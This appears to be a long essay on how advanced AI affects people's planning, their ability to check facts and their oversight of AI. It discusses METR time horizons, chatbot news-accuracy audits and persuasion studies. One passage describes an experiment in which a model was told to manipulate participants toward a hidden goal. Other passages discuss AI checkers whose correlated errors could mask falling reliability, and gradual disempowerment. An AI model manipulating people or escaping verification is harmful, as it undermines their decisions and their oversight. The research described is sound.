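In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman objected to explaining action by beliefs and desires alone. Ana, for example, can want to retrain and also want a quiet year. Once she intends to retrain, she has settled the question and can reason from that decision. For Bratman, a plan is a larger intention of this kind, and it is nearly always partial. Ana can decide in March to start a course in September without having chosen the course. Her plan raises problems to solve, such as how to pay the fees, and rules out conflicting options, such as a job abroad in October. She doesn't reconsider the plan every day, but she can revise it if the college closes or she finds that she hates the work.

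Bratman gave two main reasons why people need plans. They have limited time and attention, so it helps to do some thinking in advance. They also have to coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own at other times. A neighbour can offer Ana a regular lift to college only if he can rely on her going.

Advanced AI weakens both reasons. If an assistant could work out Ana's best next step at any moment, there would be less need to settle things in advance. It could also coordinate with the neighbour's assistant in seconds. If plans only made up for the limits of human minds, Ana could give them up without losing anything.

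In later work, Bratman argued that planning is part of running a life, as well as a useful skill. Ana's plans and policies connect what she does this year with what she did last year and will do next year. On his view, when she stands by them, acting on them is a large part of governing her own life. An assistant might lead her through ten years of steps that were each excellent but not part of anything she had decided to do.

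Some people seem to live well without long plans. Galen Strawson argued in *Against Narrativity* (2004) that he and many others don't experience their lives as a continuing story and are no worse off for it. But such people still keep promises and book trains, and they could plan further ahead if they wanted to. A person needs the ability to commit herself over years and to change her mind, though she can decide how much to use it.

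AI could undermine this ability in three ways. Someone else might make the plan, circumstances might change too fast for any plan to stay useful, or decisions might arrive faster than a person can think about them. These problems need different remedies. Giving Ana a bigger say in the plan won't help her if her new trade disappears halfway through the course. She would also need a more predictable job market, which wouldn't help much on its own if she never chose the trade.

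### How far ahead AI systems can work

The best-known measure of how much AI systems can do on their own is the 50% time horizon, proposed by Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours. The model may finish such a task in minutes, and it may also fail at something that takes a person ten minutes.

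In early 2025 the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes and the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May. METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had.

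According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model passes nearly all of them, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to half. The estimate then depends heavily on a handful of long tasks and on the curve that METR fits. The choice of tasks also changes the estimates for models with shorter horizons. The new task set raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

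The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for the systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

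Ana would also want whoever plans her career to succeed more than half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. METR publishes an 80% horizon, but METR (2026) acknowledges that it isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from one simple curve. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when scorers judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

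Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement.

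AI agents succeed less often in actual work than the horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. In October they succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to run finished models. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right about the size of the gap, but its growth is harder to interpret because staff may hand over more difficult tasks as the agents improve. Even so, the success rate on the longer tasks almost tripled in seven months.

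### A longer task still comes with its aim

METR gives models the aim of each task along with the task. Chai and Railton say more generally that people mostly supply the goals for AI agents, and the agents work out the sub-goals and steps. People also form and change those goals. Even if a model could do a year of engineering work and design a whole hospital, it would not have decided that the town should build a hospital instead of a school.

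There is some evidence that models are worse at the work closest to setting aims. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than models at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one of them doubted that this would last long.

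These gaps may well close, but even if an AI system could predict perfectly which career would please Ana, its prediction would not be her decision. Societies also have to deal with conflicts between their members' aims. Better planning can show how many fewer teachers a society could employ if it funded a pension, but people still have to decide whether to accept that trade-off.

### Ana asks for a retraining plan

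Chai and Railton use driverless taxis to show why people want to specify only a goal and some constraints. A passenger who had to dictate every turn might as well drive. Retraining differs from a taxi ride because Ana may find out what she wants from it only after she has started. Chai and Railton themselves describe action as a form of inquiry, because its results can contradict what a person expected.

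Suppose Ana tells her assistant only that she wants steady work within two years. It enrols her on a lift-repair course in a city 90 kilometres away and arranges a loan. This may serve her request very well. If she adds that she won't borrow, move or work nights, it picks a local course for care-home coordinators. If she also asks to review the plan before it commits her to an occupation, after the first term, and whenever a major assumption fails, she can make decisions at those points that the assistant would otherwise have made for her.

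| Choice | She sets the goal | She sets the goal and limits | She sets the goal, limits and review points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the retraining is for | Ana, at the start | Ana, at the start | Ana, at the start and at each review |
| Whether to accept debt, a move or night work | Assistant | Ana | Ana |
| Which occupation | Assistant | Assistant, within her limits | Ana, from options the assistant prepares |
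| Which course, timetable and forms | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| Whether to continue after a bad first term | Assistant | Assistant, within her limits | Ana |
| What to do if demand for the job falls | Assistant | Assistant, within her limits | Ana |

Limits protect Ana only against problems she thought of in advance, and she may not have known that she would find care-home rotas unbearable. Reviews let her use what she learns along the way. They also make the arrangement much more like one of Bratman's partial plans, with some questions deliberately left open for her to decide. The assistant can still do all the searching and paperwork.

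The timing of the reviews matters more than their number. They should come just before the steps that are hardest to undo, because a review held after Ana has paid a non-refundable fee leaves her little to decide. The assistant still has agenda control, since it prepares the options. Ana could weaken that control by asking what it left out, or by spending a day in a care home before she chooses.

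### Which Ana does the assistant serve?

In September Ana wants a new profession, but late one night in November, after failing a test, she wants to drop the course she is taking to enter it. Schrage's *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* takes up the economist Thomas Schelling's 1978 idea that a person resembles several selves who share a body but sometimes want different things. An assistant can be perfectly faithful to Ana and still side with whichever self is typing.

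Schrage proposes giving the assistant a charter, a set of standing instructions about what to do, what to question and when to ask. In his example, a finance chief has told an agent to flag any contract renewal above 5%. Late one night she orders it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and shows it to her instead of complying or refusing. For important decisions, it also asks her which assumption, measure of success, constraint or trade-off has changed since she made the rule.

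This would work fairly well for Ana. If she answers that nothing has changed and she is just tired, she has a reason to wait until morning, but if she answers that she has now seen the work and doesn't want to do it, she has a good reason to leave. Bratman likewise thought that people should stick to their plans through passing moods but change them when they learn something relevant.

Schrage gives more authority to commitments people make calmly and at some distance from temptation. That could favour the September Ana too much, since her calm came partly from not knowing the job. He does say that the goal is to revise one's commitments deliberately, not to stay loyal to a past self. He also takes seriously the objection that constant deliberation could erode agency by crowding out unselfconscious action, and replies that only consequential decisions need it. His paper is a proposal without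 experiments, so nobody yet knows whether such charters improve people's decisions.

### When events overtake the plan

Even a plan Ana made entirely herself can fail because the world changes. Suppose her new trade has a 10% chance of collapsing each year. The probability that it lasts until she finishes a three-year course is then 0.9³, or about 73%. If the same changes came twice as fast, those three years would contain six years' worth of change, and the probability would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

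AI development may have sped up by about this much at one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models made roughly two years of progress in the year to October 2026, mostly because researchers used AI as an assistant. People still directed the work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The finding also concerns well-defined tasks, and employers redesign jobs more slowly than developers change models. It gives Ana a reason to expect surprises, but she can't use it to predict how lift repair will change.

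Partial plans are a fairly good defence. Ana can commit to things likely to survive most changes, such as staying near her family or earning a general qualification, and choose a specialism late. A secure income would also help, because she could still support herself if one plan failed. But some worthwhile things require a long commitment to one specific path. Training a surgeon takes well over a decade, and a generation that trusted only plans of a year or two would miss out on such careers even if the work turned out to last.

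Expectations could therefore do damage even if the forecasts behind them are wrong. One precedent is the economist Joel Slemrod's 1986 finding that Americans had tended to save less in years when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater. He measured the threat by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' Doomsday Clock. The correlation could easily have other causes.

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used interest rates to infer what markets expected from AI. People who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save, which should raise long-term real interest rates. Rates were low at the time, so they concluded that markets expected neither outcome soon. Investors may have changed their minds since, and rates mostly reflect the views of people with far more money than Ana.

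Students may have begun to change their plans because of AI. In autumn 2025, enrolment in computer science fell at many American universities after years of growth. Fear of AI is a plausible reason, but technology companies had also been cutting jobs since 2022, partly because they had over-hired earlier. The fall in enrolment is therefore weak evidence that AI is changing how people plan. A better test would be to ask the same people every year what they expect from AI, then record what they study and how much they save.

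### When decisions don't wait

A driverless car has to brake without waiting for its passenger to decide. Chai and Railton expect AI agents in general to need some freedom to revise plans when there is no time for human review. This is clearly right for braking, but it becomes a problem when people treat decisions that could wait as equally urgent.

Schrage describes a finance chief who clears 17 recommendations from AI agents after midnight, before a call with investors. If she changes only one, it may be because she trusts the agents or just because she is tired. Running more agents is cheap, but the person checking their work has no more hours in the day. If Ana's assistant sent her 40 decisions a day and each needed three minutes of review, she would spend two hours a day on approvals.

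Ana could let the assistant settle most decisions and make it wait on the rest. The law already slows some decisions down. Consumers in the European Union usually have 14 days to cancel an online purchase, and few lose anything by the delay. Ana would also lose little by waiting before she signs up for a two-year course, but governments and companies with rivals often lose more when they wait.

### Short-sighted government

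Countries also make partial plans and fill them in over decades, as with pensions, railways and flood defences. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that they could lose this ability. Policy myopia means dealing with visible crises and neglecting slower risks. In Sahoo's account, AI systems make this worse when they select information for how well it holds attention. Governments move from one crisis to the next and hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow. The experts who worked on prevention leave or move to emergency work. Eventually nobody can challenge the AI systems' decisions, which still follow the values people gave them decades earlier.

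It is plausible that voters give politicians little reason to plan ahead. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although preparedness saved far more money. But a visible crisis can lead governments to spend on prevention. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the Dutch built the Delta Works, a system of dams and storm barriers, over more than four decades.

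Sahoo's claim that the decline is irreversible rests on a simulation. Let C be people's capacity to contest and modify AI decisions, and D the share of decisions they delegate, from 0 to 1. In years when people leave their capacity unused, the equation is:

next year's C = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09)

In other years the 0.09 does not apply. The equation has no term for training, hiring or practice, so C can fall or stay level but never rise. Any steady amount of delegation, however small, eventually brings it to zero. Sahoo reports that the threshold of irreversibility comes after 15 to 20 years with these figures and after 8 to 50 years with others. He treats the unchanging endpoint as a sign of robustness, but he varied only the speed of the decline and assumed its direction. He also reports that his strongest reforms would let capacity recover, but this equation cannot produce a recovery.

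Suppose instead that each year training restores a fraction *r* of whatever capacity is missing. Capacity then settles at:

C = r / (r + 0.08 × D + 0.09)

With full delegation, constant disuse and an *r* of 0.08, it settles at 32% of its full level. If people delegate half of the decisions and stay in practice, the 0.09 drops out again and it settles at 67%. These cases are also made up, but they show that the result depends on how much effort goes into keeping people able to decide. Sahoo's equation leaves out that effort.

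The choice of 0.09 is also questionable. Sahoo bases it partly on the claim that complex skills fade by 10–20% a month without practice. For this he cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, an article whose title suggests that it concerns short-term memory rather than complex skills, and that it found no decay over time.

Sahoo uses the US federal budget as historical evidence. By his classification, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation, and from about 86% to 52% of total federal spending. The percentages can't be right as he describes them. If $150 billion were 86% of the total, the government would have spent about $174 billion in 2007, but it spent about $2.7 trillion. He may have meant shares of the two categories he compared. Even correct percentages would provide little evidence about AI, because the case study doesn't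 measure how many decisions anyone delegated to AI.

Some of Sahoo's remedies are sensible even if the simulation is wrong. He suggests protecting the budgets of institutions that work on prevention, so that a crisis cannot use them up, and requiring people to deliberate on certain major decisions even when AI would be faster. A parliament could fund a staff of human forecasters for ten years at a time and require a two-thirds majority to cut the money. But this would also make it harder to close the office if its forecasts were bad.

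## Can people check what is true when AI writes and filters what they read?

A parliament can judge its forecasters by comparing their forecasts with what happened. Ana needs a similar way to judge her assistant. It tells her what courses cost, what the benefits office requires and what is in the news, and her plans depend on those answers being right.

### Origin, truth and the means to check

People call information "verified" when they know who made it, when they know it is true, or when they could check it themselves, but one of these can hold without the others. A statement that a ministry really signed can be false, and the times on a bus stop notice can be right even if nobody signed it. If the assistant correctly tells Ana that her benefits review is due on 16 November, but also opens and files the office's letters for her, she has a true belief that she cannot check.

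For the purposes of agency, Ana can check a claim if she can compare it with something its supplier doesn't control, in time to act on the result and without spending more money or effort than she can manage. Someone else can make the comparison for her. Hardly anyone tests their own tap water, for example, but laboratories do, and a worried household can hire another laboratory.

Being able to check one's beliefs matters more to agency than being right about everything. Someone with a few false beliefs can discover her mistakes and change course if she has good ways of checking them. But if she gets all her information from a single supplier, she depends on that supplier's continued goodwill, even if everything it tells her is true. That dependence is close to what Pettit means by domination.

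Access can protect even people who don't use it, because a supplier who expects some customers to compare has a reason to be accurate with everyone. That matters if most people don't check, and Shaw and Nave's participants mostly followed the chatbot's wrong answers. But this protection is weaker for AI assistants than for newspapers. All of a newspaper's readers see the same text, so one careful reader can catch a mistake for the rest. An assistant writes Ana's answer for her alone, so there may be no other reader to catch its mistakes.

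### Two cost curves

Checking could fall behind even if nobody were trying to deceive anyone. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe an economy in which the cost of automating work falls much faster than the cost of verifying it. In the simplest version of their model, each task has two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

*i* is how hard the task is to automate, from 0 to 1, and *K* is computing power combined with accumulated knowledge. For verification, *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long a mistake takes to become apparent, and *S* is the checker's experience. Firms automate a task when the cost of automating it is below the human wage, and they can afford to check the results when the cost of verification is below some budget.

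Doubling *K* halves the cost of automating each task. The cost of verification doesn't fall in the same way, because people have limited time and take years to gain experience. As *K* grows, the share of tasks worth automating rises towards 100%, while the share worth checking stays roughly the same.

The cost of checking depends heavily on the delay *t*. At a wage of 20 an hour and an *S* of 1, checking for a mistake that shows up within five minutes costs about 1.67. Bad retraining advice might take two working years, or about 3,500 hours, to show up, so checking it would cost 70,000 by the same formula. A checker with ten times the experience would cut this to 7,000 at the same wage, but Catalini and colleagues think experts' wages often rise faster than their experience does.

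They define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that firms can cheaply automate minus the share that people can afford to check. They acknowledge that this number can understate the danger. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60 out of 100 tasks and people can afford to check 50. The gap is only 10, but if just 30 tasks are in both groups, AI can cheaply do 30 that nobody can afford to check.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate many of those 30 anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm. They also expect checking to get more expensive, because people learn to check work by doing it, and automation leaves them less to do. In the model, experience, *S*, settles at the share of time people spend on ordinary work and deliberate practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If people spend 0.4 of their time on the work and 0.1 on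 practice, and experience fades at 0.1 a year, *S* settles at 5. If AI takes over the work and practice stays the same, *S* drops to 1 and every check costs five times as much. Experts speed up this process when they sell their knowledge as training data. Catalini and colleagues call the end state a "Hollow Economy", with high measured output and little human control.

This result depends largely on a definition. Under that definition, a check counts as execution rather than human verification once a machine can run it, as with an automatic software test. The remaining checks are slow and human by definition, so it is not surprising that computing power does not make them cheap.

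The formula also counts waiting as work. Catalini and colleagues defend this by arguing that the checker is liable for as long as a mistake could emerge. This makes sense for an insurer, but if Ana asks a careers adviser for a second opinion, she doesn't pay for two years of the adviser's time. In the model, the gap also need not keep widening, because better tools for monitoring AI systems can shorten *t* and training can raise *S*. Catalini and colleagues describe how checking could fall behind but don't measure whether it has, since they don't estimate either cost curve from data.

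The model is most convincing for advice that takes years to prove wrong. It is less convincing for a benefits deadline, which anyone with access to the office's rules can look up in minutes. But even five-minute checks take too much time when there are enough of them.

### Checking 1,000 claims

Suppose an AI system writes a guide to benefits that contains 1,000 factual claims, and an official needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks. Checking a random sample of 50 takes just over four hours. If a fraction *f* of the system's claims are false, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one false claim is:

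1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the claims are false, the official has a 92% chance of finding at least one false claim in the sample of 50. If 0.5% are false, the chance is only 22%. To have a 92% chance at the lower error rate, the official would have to check about 510 claims, which would take almost 43 hours. A more accurate system is better for readers, but its errors are harder to find, and the official has less reason to keep looking for them.

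If the guide contained 50 false claims, the official would have a 92% chance of finding at least one, but her sample would contain only two or three on average. The rest would stay in unless she took the first error as a reason to check everything. If she found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be nearly 6%. These figures also assume that she recognises every error in her sample. If she noticed only half of them, her chance of finding at least one would fall from 92% to 72%.

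She can do better by checking every important claim and sampling the rest. If 20 of the claims concern deadlines and payments, she can check all 20 in under two hours. But she needs experience to know which claims matter, and people could lose that experience once AI writes all the guides.

### How often AI answers about news are wrong

Researchers have reported error rates for AI answers about news and elections from about 5% to 45%, mainly because they count different things.

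*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest international studies of AI assistants' answers about news. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers put 30 core questions to the free default versions, and journalists rated the anonymised answers, as Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* explains. In one answer, Copilot relied on a 2006 article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was "underway in Oxford". Of the direct quotations in the answers, 12% were inaccurate.

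DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that 45% of more than 3,000 answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was missing, misleading or wrong attribution, found in 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Bad sourcing makes it especially hard for people to check an answer, because a reader who follows the link finds nothing useful there. The assistants had been improving. Sims's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* puts the share of answers with serious errors at 37%, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study, presumably on a narrower set of comparable answers. The models have changed since then.

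NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on more recent tests by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). In October, before the American midterm elections of November 2026, IFPG found that 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About one in three of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic objected that IFPG had reached Claude partly through an interface for software developers, where some safeguards may have been off. IFPG replied that it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

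Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, reported higher rates. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that in Forum AI's May study, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that is right, readers who judge accuracy by polish are worse off than if they ignored it. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that a later Forum AI study of eight models found an error rate of almost 40%. In one case, Gemini told Pennsylvanians that the deadline for requesting a postal ballot was a week later than it actually was. However, Forum AI graded the May answers with its own AI model, so its figures depend partly on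 how well that model checks facts.

A fairer test would compare AI with what people would otherwise use. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions, written by journalists and the monitoring company NewsGuard, based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left falsehoods unchallenged less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google disputed the method and said such questions were rare.

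| Test | Questions | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | General news, four assistants | 45% with a significant problem, 20% with a major inaccuracy | Journalists |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections, four chatbots | 36% with at least one factual error | Forum AI's own AI model |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | 30 questions based on state propaganda | About three-quarters debunked | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact-checks |
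| IFPG, October 2026 | Voters' questions, seven AI products | 5.1% with a clear factual error; 13.9% wrong or outdated on how to vote | Researchers at Dewey Square Group, working for IFPG |

Accurate AI answers often depend on slow human work. In late October, AFP's fact-checkers debunked a video clip that made an unfounded accusation against a Senate candidate in Texas. When NewsGuard asked about the accusation, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI summaries repeated it. When AFP asked later, after many others had also debunked it, the AI tools cited professional fact-checkers. If AI answers draw readers and income away from fact-checkers, future answers may have less of their work to cite.

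### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that people find false claims less convincing than true ones. If they did, errors would matter less. The paper's four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, compared AI systems with human persuaders, some of whom could win prizes of up to £1,000. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, then rated it again. The table shows how far their ratings moved compared with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

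| Human persuader | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and conversations with professional fundraisers by under 7 pence.

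The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with how much of what the partner said was inaccurate (r = 0.05).

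An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, but checking 37 claims at five minutes each would take about three hours. A person can't realistically check claims that fast, even if each one is easy to look up.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the paid participants had conversations most voters would not seek out. But Ana talks to her assistant every day, so it could renew a small effect in any conversation.

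A natural remedy would be to forbid manipulation while allowing honest argument. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons and evidence to weigh, from manipulation, which gets around her reasoning or exploits its weaknesses. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested their own company's Gemini 3 Pro. Their 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. One group talked to a model told to use manipulative tactics towards a hidden goal. A second talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A third read one-sided cards.

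In the policy conversations, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when not. The two versions usually did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds or acted. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, though the researchers did not correct those correlations for multiple comparisons. The model was most effective on investments and least on health, where in one comparison it did worse than the cards.

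A filter that removed manipulative language would therefore probably leave much of a model's influence intact. Persuasion is also harder to distinguish from manipulation when a model makes so many claims. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, and a person has very little time to scrutinize 37 claims in 14 minutes.

### Records of origin and labels

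Provenance is a record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. The best-known provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others founded in 2021. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a statement of who or what made the file and how it was edited. It also computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it. If someone later alters the file, its hash no longer matches the one in the record.

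A file's signed record proves only who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The signer can still lie, or can photograph a fake image on a screen. Many websites remove the record when they process an upload, and a screenshot loses it too, so readers can infer very little from a missing record.

For someone like Ana, the technique could be more useful for official text than for photographs. The benefits office could sign each deadline it issues, and the assistant would have to pass on the signed original with its summary. Her phone could then instantly confirm that the assistant had not changed the date. The office could still have set the wrong date, but Ana would know whom to complain to. Catalini and colleagues see this technique as a way to make some checks practical again, and they expect buyers to pay extra for content with a credible record of origin.

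Labelling is a simpler remedy. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. For systems that were already on the market, a 2026 amendment gives companies until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

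These duties cover where content comes from, not whether it is true. Ana already knows that her assistant is an AI system, so a label saying so doesn't help her with the deadline. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Labelling only some content can also mislead people. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people found the false headlines without warnings more believable. Labels are still useful against impersonation, where people mostly need to know the origin. Someone watching a video of the prime minister resigning, for example, needs to know whether a camera recorded it.

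### Auditors

An independent auditor can test thousands of answers, which Ana can't do herself. The election studies are early examples of this, and the companies' responses to such tests show how audits can go wrong. After NPR sent Microsoft the propaganda questions that its search summaries had failed, those questions no longer produced a summary. This protects people who ask exactly those questions, but it doesn't show how the summaries handle the thousands of questions that nobody tested. Auditors would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

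They also need money from someone other than the company they are judging. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories polluted less. An AI company's answers are harder to grade than factory emissions, but auditors chosen and paid by the company would have much the same incentives.

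Liability would give companies a reason to want good audits. In Catalini and colleagues' model, firms check too little because they pay for the whole check but bear only part of the harm from skipping it. If the company behind Ana's assistant had to compensate users when the assistant caused them to miss deadlines, the company would have good reason to check deadlines first.

### When AI checks AI

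People can't read as fast as AI systems write, so AI will probably do most of the checking. This can work well. If an AI system writes 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and an AI checker catches 90% of the errors, only five remain. A second checker that also catches 90%, but whose misses are independent of the first's, would leave half an error on average. If it misses exactly the same errors as the first, all five remain, even though they have passed two checks. A buyer who tested each checker separately could not tell which case applied, because each checker would catch 90% of errors either way.

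Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check work can make the share of verified work look stable while actual reliability falls. They assume that the AI systems' errors are strongly correlated, but they don't measure the correlation. Elliot Kim and colleagues found some evidence for this assumption in 2025, when they compared hundreds of language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

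Any source used to check another might itself need checking, and so on without end. People have always been able to live with this problem because a newspaper, a neighbour and a court record rarely go wrong for the same reason. If Ana doubts her AI assistant, she can ask a second and a third, but if all three run on one company's model under different brand names, she has asked the same source three times. The company could also change all three answers with one update, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

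Checkers that read the same few web pages can fail together, even when different companies built them. Gemini and Copilot belong to rival companies, and both repeated the accusation against the Texas candidate. Microsoft explained that little reliable information had been available when NewsGuard asked. Checkers therefore need different evidence as well as different models. They also need owners who gain nothing by protecting the system under test and who don't depend on its supplier for access or income.

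An auditor can measure how independent two checkers are by planting 200 false claims in a batch and recording which ones each checker misses. If each misses 20 and they are independent, they should have about two misses in common. If they have 18 in common, the second checker adds almost nothing. The planted errors must resemble real ones, which is difficult because nobody knows what the errors that everyone has missed look like.

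At some point, checking has to rely on something that no AI supplier controls, such as a hand count of ballots, a laboratory measurement or an official who can open the file. Ana might ask the benefits office to post its letters to her as well as sending them to the assistant. She could then spot mistakes the assistant made in reading them. But if the office's own AI system had calculated the wrong deadline, the letter and the assistant would both give her that date. Someone at the office would need to know the rules well enough to work out the correct one by hand.

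## Does the ability to leave protect people?

If the letter and the assistant both give Ana the wrong date, and nobody at the office will correct it, she could change assistants, ask for a person to decide her claim, join a community that doesn't use AI, or emigrate. She can leave without persuading anyone that she is right, so exit can help people whose complaints have failed. It is less clear whether it helps the neighbours who stay.

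### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman asked what makes an organisation recover when it gets worse. Its customers or members can leave (exit) or try to change it from within by complaining, voting or protesting (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes people stay for a while even when they could do better elsewhere. This allows more time for voice to have an effect, but it also lets managers ignore people for longer.

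Hirschman began by asking why competition with lorries for freight had not forced the Nigerian railways to improve their poor service. The state covered the railways' losses, so they could afford to lose customers, and the first customers to switch were the ones who would have complained most effectively. He saw the same pattern in American schools. When a public school declines, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people most likely to improve it.

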